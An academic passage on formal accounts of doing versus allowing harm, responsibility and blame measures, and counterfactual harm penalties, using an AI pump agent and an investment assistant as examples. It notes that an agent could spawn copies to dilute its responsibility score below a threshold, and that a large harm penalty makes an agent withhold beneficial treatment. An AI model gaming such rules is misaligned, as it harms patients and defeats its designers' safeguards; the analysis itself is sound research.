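Warren Quinn asks whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. Contribution A is more direct than contribution B if B explains the harm only by explaining A. Suppose a rescuer drives two injured men to hospital and passes a third man trapped in the path of a boulder. The driving explains the third man's death only because it explains why nobody freed him, so the rescuer's most direct contribution is an inaction. A program could apply this test by finding the last fact about the agent on the causal graph's path to the injury. That fact is the silence in case 4, which Quinn's test classifies as allowing, and the switching off in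 case 5, which it classifies as doing.

Quinn adds an exception. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run in order to reach a destination. Quinn says that the passenger kills, because the train continues on the passenger's behalf. By the same reasoning, an agent controlling an infusion pump does harm if it leaves a toxic infusion running in order to finish on schedule, even though it issues no new command. This handles continuous control better than an inaction baseline does, but the program must be able to determine why the agent left the pump running.

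Bennett's test is the easiest to compute. Let 𝒜 be the set of ways the agent could have behaved at the time, and let p be the share of them that would have led to the harm. The agent's contribution was positive (roughly, doing harm) if p is below one half, and negative (roughly, allowing it) if p is above one half. Suppose the pump agent has ten commands: give the dose, sound the alarm, switch off the interlock, and seven harmless ones such as logging a reading or dimming the screen.

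| Case | Commands followed by injury | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain doing | Give the dose | 1/10 | Doing |
| 2. Preemption | All of them | 10/10 | Allowing |
| 3. Overdetermination | All of them | 10/10 | Allowing |
| 4. Failing to prevent | All except the alarm | 9/10 | Allowing |
| 5. Removing a protection | Give the dose, switch off the interlock | 2/10 | Doing |

The answers for cases 4 and 5 are intuitive, but the answer for case 2 is clearly wrong. Howard-Snyder's objection applies again, since most things Sassan could have done would have led to Victor's death by one gun or the other. Bennett replied that the relevant fact is Victor's death at a particular time, and that most of Sassan's options would have delayed it. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the story so that Baxter's backup shot would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

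Quinn objects to Bennett's test with a case about keeping still. If Henry does not move, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent it. Most of Henry's options would save Bill, so Bennett's test implies that he does harm by keeping still, though most people would say he allows it. Bennett thinks such examples mislead us because keeping still is so rarely the only way to bring something about. He also thinks the share of available movements that would lead to a harm has no moral importance in itself. In his view, killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

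For a software agent, the result also depends on how its commands are counted. Suppose a new version of the pump offers the alarm in 20 different tones, each with its own command. The agent now has 29 commands, and only nine of them lead to injury in case 4, so p falls to about 0.31. Keeping silent now counts as "doing harm", although only the choice of alarm tones has changed. A programmer can split or merge an agent's commands at will, whereas a human body has a fixed range of movements.

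### Who supplied the protection

Foot's answer for case 5 is too lenient and Quinn's can be too strict. Jeff McMahan showed this with the example of someone who jumps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has placed below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the jumper die. Both remove the same protection, so a rule that treats all such removals alike can't give both answers.

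McMahan's rule needs three facts about the protection. Removing it is merely allowing harm if and only if

(the remover provided it) and (it needs further help from the remover, or it is not yet in operation).

In case 5, the hospital installed the interlock, so the first condition fails and the agent did harm. But suppose there is no interlock, and the agent has been watching the nurse's entries and blocking mistakes itself. If it stops to attend to another patient, it withdraws its own continuing help and only allows the injury. That classification seems right, although the agent may still be breaking a duty.

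Samuel Rickless objects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net, and that moving it is allowing harm in every version. Woollard replies with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another building. If he takes his own net, he declines to let the jumper use it. Woollard judges that he does harm only if he takes the jumper's net, which removes a protection that belonged to the jumper.

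In Woollard's own account, the victim's claim to the protection is decisive. An agent does harm when a complete chain of facts she calls "substantial" leads from the agent to the victim. Mere absences do not normally count as substantial, so silence breaks the chain, but the absence of a barrier does count if the barrier belonged to the victim. The verdict in case 5 therefore depends on whether the patient has a claim to the interlock. The hospital owns the device but installed it to protect the patient, so "doing harm" is the more natural answer. One review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. Other philosophers, including Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, treat the removal of protections as a separate category. Barry and Øverland hold that an agent should sacrifice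 more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

A designer can use the facts that McMahan and Woollard rely on without settling this dispute. A hospital can record who installed each safeguard, whom it protects, whether it is operating and who may switch it off. The agent then cannot change the verdict by renaming a variable or disabling the safeguard every night. The record also helps with the interlock that needs a signal every second, which the tests based on inaction and on traced events got wrong. By McMahan's rule, an agent that stops sending the signal does harm if the hospital lists the signal as part of its own safeguard, because the agent removes a protection it did not provide. The agent merely allows the injury if the hospital lists the signal as help that the agent is free to withdraw.

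## Measuring how responsible the agent is

In case 3, where either dose would have been enough, the agent's dose is a cause of the injury, or part of one, just as it is in case 1, where the agent acts alone. Many people would hold the agent less responsible when it did not act alone. Several measures express that judgement as a number from 0 to 1, and a designer might then use the number in a rule, such as one forbidding any action that would make the agent more than one tenth responsible for an injury. Such a rule would be dangerous because of how these measures treat groups.

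### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from the original Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us change other variables until the outcome depends on the event. They count the changes. If k is the smallest number that will do, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A but-for cause needs no changes and scores 1, while an event that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority scores 1. In case 3, the injury depends on the agent's dose if we suppose that the nurse gives none. That is one change, so the agent and the nurse each score 1/2.

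Suzy's throw at the bottle scores 1/2 in the simple model, because we have to suppose that Billy does not throw. It scores 1 in the detailed model, because we only hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, which changes nothing. Chockler and Halpern add that her score returns to 1/2 if we rule out situations in which Billy throws and misses. The same kind of restriction would cause a problem in case 2, where the injury depends on the agent's dose only if we keep the nurse from stepping in. If we rule that out because the nurse reliably steps in, the agent's dose scores 0 and no longer counts as a cause. To get 1/2, the model needs another variable for whether the nurse is standing by.

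The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does not let us change variables to values they never had, so it needs a different count. *Actual Causality* (Halpern, 2016) sets the degree of responsibility at 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, and we choose the cause and the fixed variables that make k smallest. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes together form a cause, so each voter still scores 1/6, and each dose in case 3 still scores 1/2. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses this measure to find out who is responsible when a team's plan fails.

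In Case 2, we have to hold the nurse's dose fixed, so the agent scores 1/2 instead of 1. If nine nurses were standing ready, each with a separate variable, we would have to hold all nine doses fixed and the agent would score 1/10, even though nobody else touched the pump. The older formula is therefore safer for preemption.

A score of 1 means that the outcome depended on the event, though others may also have contributed. A voter on the winning side scores 1 whether the vote was 1–0 or 100–99. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score. In case 4, the silent agent, the nurse and the visitor who could have shouted all score 1.

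The formula also ignores the size of each contribution. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest weighting the variables, so that the score becomes the weight of the event divided by the combined weight of the event and the changes. But here either person could have saved the porch by staying away, so both score 1, with or without weights. The proposal works if either load alone would break the porch. Each person then scores 1/2 without weights, while with weights the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.1.

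### What the agent knew

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knew before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considers possible. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The man who fired the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If the man who fired the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

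Suppose there is an 80% chance that the nurse is about to give the same dose as the pump agent, as in case 3, and a 20% chance that the agent will act alone, as in case 1. The agent's degree of blame is then 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If it were certain of acting alone, its degree of blame would be 1.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. A doctor who has not read about a drug's side effects may think it harmless, and the blame for a patient's death is 0 given the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high given the beliefs the doctor would then have held. Scoring the pump agent by its own beliefs would give it a reason not to open the patient's record. The sum should instead use the probabilities the agent would have had after making the checks its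 job requires.

The probability that an action caused a harm changes once the harm is known to have occurred. If Joe sprays insecticide on his corn, his neighbour's chance of catching a cold rises from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so beforehand the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying was a cause is one in three. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

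### What the agent could have changed, and at what cost

Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Tom's death depended on Bob's choice, so Bob's degree of responsibility is 1, yet few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore include the cost of the alternative. Let a be the action, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome:

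δ = max{0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)}

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (K − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}) / K

Here c(a) is the expected cost of doing a, and K is a number larger than the cost of any option. The larger K is, the less an alternative's high cost reduces the agent's blame. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

In case 4, suppose the patient is certain to be injured if the agent stays silent and has a 10% chance of injury if it sounds the alarm. Sounding the alarm has a cost of 2 because it would interrupt another patient's treatment, and staying silent has a cost of 0. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for staying silent is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with K = 10, and 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88 with K = 100.

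An agent is blameworthy for an outcome only if another available action would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose six people are certain to die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would reduce one person's risk of death to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If the agent doesn't pull it, its degree of blameworthiness is 0 for those five deaths and, provided that pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

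Because δ compares the chances with and without the action, this measure has the same failures as the but-for test. In case 2, an agent that is certain the nurse would give the dose has a δ of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. They accept that Jones is not blameworthy for the death if Black was certain to succeed, even though Jones intended to kill and the poison was an actual cause. They add that nobody can be certain of such a backup, so in practice the degree is above 0. But a pump agent that was 95% sure the nurse would give the dose would still score only 0.05.

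They think moral responsibility requires causation and intention as well as blameworthiness, and they define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act had that thing already been settled. To test this, we fix some outcome variables at the values the action would give them and check whether an alternative action is then at least as good for the agent. The variables the agent intends to affect are the smallest set for which this happens. For example, suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus's death were already settled, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. He would still have a reason if only Sibella's death were settled, so he did not intend to kill her.

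This test distinguishes the thief from the merciful shot, even though their equations are identical. If Eve were already certain not to torture Bob, Alice would have no reason to shoot him, but a thief who wanted Bob's dollar would still take it. But the test needs the agent's utility function, and a language model does not come with one written down. The result also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a loop of track. If the causal model has separate variables for the collision and the death, whoever diverted the trolley intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intended his death.

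### Why a threshold lets groups do harm

When n agents act and any m of them would have been enough to cause the harm, n − m others have to hold back before one agent's action becomes decisive. Each agent's degree of responsibility is then 1/(n − m + 1) under both the original and the modified version. If eleven AI agents each give the patient a full overdose at the same moment, each scores 1/11, so all of them comply with a rule that forbids scores above one tenth. The patient suffers the same injury as in case 1, where the single agent would have broken the rule. An agent that can start copies of itself could lower its score on purpose.

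Chockler and Halpern also use their measure to check how well a computer system tolerates faults, where a low degree of responsibility is desirable. If three states of a system each satisfy a requirement, each has a degree of 1/3, and the requirement is still met if any two fail. But if eleven agents injure a patient and each has a degree of 1/11, ten of them could hold back and the patient would still be injured. A threshold on the degree of responsibility therefore permits the injuries that are hardest for any one agent to prevent.

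An agent's degree of blameworthiness can be even lower than its degree of responsibility. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is almost certain that 10 others will, so they all overfish. Each then has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, but a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. We also can't judge them by more reasonable beliefs instead, because their predictions were correct.

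Under a standard principle of American tort law, which Chockler and Halpern report, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else's wrongdoing was also a cause. If Suzy and Billy break Ned's $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy. A rule for machines could similarly check whether the action is a cause or part of one, and use the size of the score only to rank agents afterwards. When the agent is uncertain, the threshold should then apply to the probability that its action will be part of a cause. That probability is 1 for each of the eleven agents, however small its share of the responsibility. Blameworthiness cannot be used instead, even with a threshold of 0, because an agent that is certain of a backup has a blameworthiness of exactly 0.

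### Sharing out a group's score

Another remedy is to assess the group first. Friedenberg and Halpern compare the chance of the bad outcome as things stood with its chance under each way the group could have coordinated, then discount the difference by how hard that coordination would have been. The fishermen score high as a group if a system of fines would have been easy to set up and effective, and low if no two of them speak the same language.

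Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, which economists first used to share out a surplus that several producers had created together (*From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, 2021). If members join the group one at a time, each member's share is the amount by which the group's score rises when that member joins, averaged over every possible joining order. Friedenberg and Halpern want the shares to add up to the group's score and to stay the same if the members are renamed. They also want a member's share not to fall if that member comes to add at least as much to every possible group. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all these conditions.

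In one worked example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that all seven members think should pass. One member voted no, believing that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that members could raise those chances by lobbying. Given her beliefs, the group's degree is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 instead of 2,000, her share would rise to 0.120.

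In the hospital case, a group scores 1 if its members could have prevented the injury while everyone else kept to their plans, and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the agent's score, then the nurse's.

| Case | Original degree | Modified degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain doing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2. Preemption | 1, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3. Overdetermination | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
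| 4. Failing to prevent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5. Removing a protection | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In case 2, the nurse gets half the responsibility for a dose that the agent gave, because this method scores groups only by who could have prevented the injury. In case 4, adding the visitor cuts the agent's share to a third, so the Shapley value dilutes responsibility even where the older measures do not. Eleven agents who overdose a patient together get 1/11 each, as before. The designer gains a group total that stays at 1, and a rule can apply to that total.

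The Shapley value is better than the degree of responsibility at comparing people within a group. It gives each winning voter 1/100 in a 100–99 vote and 1 in a 1–0 vote. In a three-player example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the smallest responsible groups are players 1 and 3, and players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. If every group that contains one of these pairs scores 1, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to player 3 and 1/6 to each of the others. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the Shapley value to games that model what each player knows.

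Some philosophers doubt that a group's responsibility can always be divided among its members. Cooper compared it to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be split into a definite part for each. If Cooper is right, the members' shares need not add up to the group's total responsibility, and a designer has one more reason to apply the rule to the group.

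### How much harm, and to how many people

A bruise and a death can get the same degree of responsibility. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm by extending their conditions H1 and H2. If X = x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

where d is the default utility. The harm that the action does is the largest such value over all alternatives, or 0 if it causes no such difference. In other words, we measure the shortfall from the default or from the alternative outcome, whichever is lower.

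In a restaurant example, the bill is $100, a $20 tip is customary, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves only $1 of the $5, she does a harm of 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, even though the waiter would prefer all $30.

In case 2, the agent's dose does a harm of 1. In case 3, its dose alone does no harm on this account, so the agent's part in the harm is zero rather than a smaller share. Beckers and colleagues leave a theory that combines harm with blame to future work.

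Taking the largest value over all alternatives is controversial. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so both leave 80% alive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, and treatment 2 harms the 10% whom it kills and who would otherwise have recovered. Beckers and colleagues, assuming that the effects are independent, get 16% for treatment 1, which are the patients who die after it and whom treatment 2 would have cured, and 20% for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that this forces us to compare every action with the best possible one in each state the patient might be in, although the doctor does not know which state is the real one.

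When the context is uncertain, Beckers and colleagues multiply the harm in each context by a weight that depends on its probability, then add up the results. The weights need not equal the probabilities, because people sometimes ignore small risks and sometimes exaggerate them. They use this to explain a puzzle from Norcross. One premature death seems worse than any number of headaches, and exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from poison gas seems worse than one death. Yet hardly anyone objects if five million people with headaches drive to the pharmacy at the same risk. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost 0 and overweight the risk from gas. That may well be how people think, but both cases involve five expected deaths. An agent that rounded each person's risk down to 0 would ignore all five deaths, which is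 another form of dilution because the risk is spread over many victims.

Beckers and colleagues combine the harm to several people by adding up the individual amounts and then adjusting for fairness. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random seems better than one that harms 1,000 members of a poor minority. So the modeller lists in advance the groups that need protection, and adds a penalty α if the average harm in any of them exceeds the average for everyone by β.

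Their main example is a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They argue that if the default is for everyone's present state of health to continue, taking the organs harms Billy and refusing to take them harms no one. This holds only if the patients' default includes dying of their illness. If their default is survival, refusing harms all five, and simply adding up the harms favours killing Billy by 5 to 1.

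The penalty can reverse the plain sum's result, which favours killing Billy for his organs. Each of the six people is treated as a separate group. If the hospital takes the organs, Billy's harm is 1 and the average is 1/6, a gap of 5/6. If it refuses, each patient's harm is 1 and the average is 5/6, a gap of 1/6. With β at 1/2, the penalty applies only to taking the organs, and any α above 4 makes that the more harmful choice. With β at 1/10, the penalty applies to both options and cancels out, so killing Billy is still favoured.

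## Estimating harm before acting, when outcomes are uncertain

Adding up harm across people requires a figure for each person, and an agent that has yet to act can only estimate it. Richens and colleagues average their measure of harm over the outcomes that the same person might have under the action and under the default action:

expected harm = Σ P(y, y*) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y is the outcome of the action, y* is the outcome of the default action for the same person, and P(y, y*) is the probability of that pair. Expected benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed.

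For any pair of outcomes, either the harm or the benefit is 0, so benefit minus harm is just U(y) − U(y*). Averaging over all pairs gives an identity:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. This can hide how much harm a treatment does, as in the example of the disease that kills half of untreated patients. Richens and colleagues assume that three hidden traits occur independently among these patients. Half are robust and would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

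| | Recover | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients. An agent that looked only at recovery rates would be indifferent between the two treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

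Averaging does not solve preemption, so in case 2 an agent that estimates harm in advance still needs the path-specific measure.

### A penalty for harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

harm-penalised utility = U − λ × harm

The identity implies that an agent maximising this quantity needs 1 + λ units of expected benefit to offset each unit of expected harm. The agent is indifferent to harm if λ is 0 and seeks harm if λ is negative.

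Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. The choice is harder when treatment 1 is unavailable, because whoever sets λ decides how many patients the agent lets die untreated to avoid killing others with treatment 2. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so an agent with λ above 3 withholds treatment 2. Out of every 100 patients, 50 then die instead of 20. The agent spares 10 patients whom the treatment would have killed, but lets 40 die whom it would have saved.

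The penalty does prevent harm that the agent could avoid without giving up expected utility. An action is needlessly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Richens and colleagues call such actions "strictly harmful", a term unrelated to the strict harm of the rival definition. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never chooses a needlessly harmful action, because the alternative would score higher.

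### The investment assistant

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

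An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus r times its variance, as in standard portfolio theory. The best multiple of the investment is K = 1/(200r), which scores 1/(4r). The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000r, and cancelling scores 80. No value of r makes the clever trade the best option. When r is just below 0.003125, the assistant multiplies the investment by 1.6, and above that it cancels the investment. Yet the trade would have left Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. The assistant rejects it because the variance term penalises the trade for market swings that would have occurred anyway.

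Cancelling the investment removes the risk but does harm. On average over all possible returns, Alice loses about $51 because the investment would sometimes have paid more than $80, and gains about $31 because it would sometimes have paid less. Cancelling therefore lowers her expected return by $20.

The harm-averse assistant never cancels. The clever trade has an expected harm of 0, while multiplying the investment by K has an expected harm of about 8.33 × (K − 1) dollars. If the harm penalty λ is above roughly 11.9, the assistant makes the clever trade. Below that value it chooses K = 20, as the assistant that ignores harm does, and Alice has a 16% chance of losing money on a stake 20 times larger than the one she chose. Even a λ of 10 permits this gamble, so a designer who cares about large losses needs a limit on risk as well as a penalty for harm.

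### Objectives defined on outcomes alone

A better reward might remove the need for counterfactual reasoning. If treatment 2 is the dangerous one, clinicians could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, and an agent trained on those scores would choose treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such reward works in every environment. Their theorem covers any objective that averages some function of the action, the circumstances and the outcome, including expected utility, risk-averse objectives and rewards learned from human feedback. It requires a default action and at least two others, where the best result of each action is better than the worst result of any other. Under these conditions, for every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

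Two hospitals illustrate the idea of the proof. In hospital A, the treatments work as in the table above. In hospital B, treatment 1 kills 10% of patients, all of whom would have recovered untreated, and treatment 2 harms nobody. Recovery rates are the same in both hospitals, at 50% without treatment and 80% with either one. An objective that depends only on actions and outcomes therefore gives each treatment the same value in both hospitals, and must rank the treatments the same way. If it favours treatment 1, it is needlessly harmful in hospital B, and if it favours treatment 2, it is needlessly harmful in hospital A. If it ranks them equally, the agent may pick the more harmful treatment in either hospital.

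The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists, but not that it is likely. It also measures harm against a chosen default action, and the measured harm could differ under another default. The theorem would not apply to an agent that always took the default action, since its expected harm would always be 0. The proof excludes this case by making the agent choose between other options, so the theorem applies only to agents expected to do something besides the default.

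A more serious limitation is that an agent that penalises harm chooses correctly in both hospitals only because Richens and colleagues assume it has the right causal model of each. The two hospitals produce identical records of treatments and outcomes, so if the agent had to learn the model from those records, it could not tell the hospitals apart either. The theorem shows that avoiding harm requires more information than outcomes provide, but not where that information could come from.

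### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to aripiprazole, a drug for psychotic disorders, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to trial data from patients with schizoaffective disorder. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve on a standard scale:

improvement = θ₁ × dose + θ₂ × f(dose) + noise

The function f is a smooth curve. The coefficients vary at random around 0.937 for θ₁ and −1.156 for θ₂, so the average improvement rises with the dose, peaks and then falls. The default action is a dose of zero, and utility is the improvement. A dose harms a patient if, given their coefficients, they would have done better without the drug.

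The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg, which reduces expected harm by roughly three quarters and the effect by about 1%. Richens and colleagues justify such a large λ by the high ratio of benefit to harm that medicine normally requires. They also report that a lower dose can reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. By their formula, that dose is about 16.3 mg.

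These percentages look large partly because the harm is so small. With the published coefficients, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The study shows that a dose chosen for its average effect can carry avoidable harm, though very little in this model.

The expected harm is small partly because the model assumes each patient has the same noise at every dose, so the noise cancels when we compare a dose with no dose. No trial can show whether this assumption is right. If a patient's noise could have been different without the drug, more patients would have done better untreated, and the expected harm would be larger.

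### Why a trial cannot measure harm

Calculating expected harm requires P(y, y*), the probability of a pair of outcomes for the same person. Each patient in a randomised trial receives only one treatment, so the trial measures only the proportion who recover under each treatment.

Recovery rates still limit the possibilities. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds in 2000 on what they call probabilities of causation, such as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action. For a treatment with two possible outcomes, the share of patients harmed is

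- at least max{0, P(recover untreated) − P(recover treated)}, and
- at most min{P(recover untreated), P(die treated)}.

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, compared with 50% for no treatment, so the trial tells us that each harms between 0% and 20% of patients. Where the true figure lies depends on how the two outcomes go together in the same patient:

| Of the 20% who die after treatment | Share of all patients harmed |
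|---|---|
| All would have died untreated | 0% |
| Half would have recovered untreated, as if the two outcomes were independent | 10% |
| All would have recovered untreated | 20% |

The first row shows treatment 1 and the second shows treatment 2. Richens and colleagues know what the rows contain only because they specified how each treatment works.

When the causal model is unknown, they suggest using the upper bound on harm in the penalty, which guarantees that the agent never exceeds its permitted ratio of harm to benefit. But this can make the agent too cautious. Both treatments then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and with λ above 1.5 it refuses even treatment 1, which harms nobody.

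Researchers can narrow the bounds on harm by adding assumptions. The strongest is monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. It reduces the estimated harm to 0 because it rules out harm from the start. A milder assumption is that patients who do better than average under one treatment also tend to do better under another. Sawant and Stensrud object that such assumptions are untestable in principle, because they concern outcomes that never occur together, and that the bounds quickly become uninformative when researchers relax the assumptions.

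Better data about patients can help more. Suppose a blood test could identify the robust patients, who all recover without treatment. In a trial, 20% of them would die on treatment 2 and none on treatment 1. Those who died would have recovered without treatment, and the other patients would not have recovered without it, so the harm is exactly 10% for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. Real tests are rarely so informative. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that patient characteristics can tighten the bounds when there are only two outcomes, but expect much less improvement for outcomes on a continuous scale.

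Another option is to learn a causal model from data and use it to generate the missing outcomes. Richens and colleagues cite a neural network that takes the brain scan of a patient with multiple sclerosis and generates the scan the patient would have had without the disease. A second model could predict healthy years of life from each scan, and the difference between the two predictions would estimate the harm. A network like this produces a definite number, but we cannot check it using recovery rates alone, for the same reason that we cannot use them to tell the two hospitals apart.

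Simulations are an exception. If a program records all its random inputs, we can rerun it from the same point with a different action and observe both outcomes. Developers who test an agent in a simulated hospital can therefore measure its harm directly, at least within the simulation. Knowing the mechanism also helps. An engineer can inspect the interlock in case 5 to find out whether it would have blocked the nurse's dose, without running a trial. Uncertainty about pairs of outcomes matters most in cases like drug reactions, where we can't inspect the mechanism.

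*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends this bounding approach, called partial identification, to harm along particular causal paths. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the harm rate (the proportion of people harmed) from the harm value (the expected loss) and focuses on the rate.

### The dispute over unmeasurable harms

Statisticians and medical researchers disagree about whether to base decisions on a quantity that no trial can measure. The alternative, which its supporters call interventionist, compares only the average results of each option.

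The two approaches often agree. By the identity, benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility, so the unobservable pairs of outcomes cancel out if we weight benefit and harm equally. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. They were replying to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals altogether.

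The disagreement begins when harm counts for more than benefit, which is true for any positive λ. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by the counterfactual approach will in general let more people die. The agent that withholds treatment 2 is an example. They also quote Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

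Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, make the objection with an example of two guns, each holding one bullet. One gun has six chambers and the other has seven, so anyone forced to play should choose the seven-chamber gun. Suppose that surviving with the six-chamber gun, when the other would have killed you, is worth 1, and the reverse is worth 0.5. If the two results are independent, the six-chamber gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the seven-chamber gun scores 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so following the rule means choosing the six-chamber gun, even though it is more likely to kill you.

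Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that giving extra weight to harm one causes can be reasonable in another case with the same probabilities. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Five in six arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven would avoid it under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. The extra weight is absurd in the case of the guns because nobody has a reason to prefer one gun's victims to the other's.

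The reply defends unequal weights, but the 12% figure assumes independence. Based on the rearrest rates alone, bail could harm anywhere from 0% to 14% of arrestees. When harm is weighted twice as heavily as benefit, release is better only if bail harms more than about 2.4% of arrestees. The data don't show whether harm exceeds that threshold, so the judge can't determine from them which choice is better.

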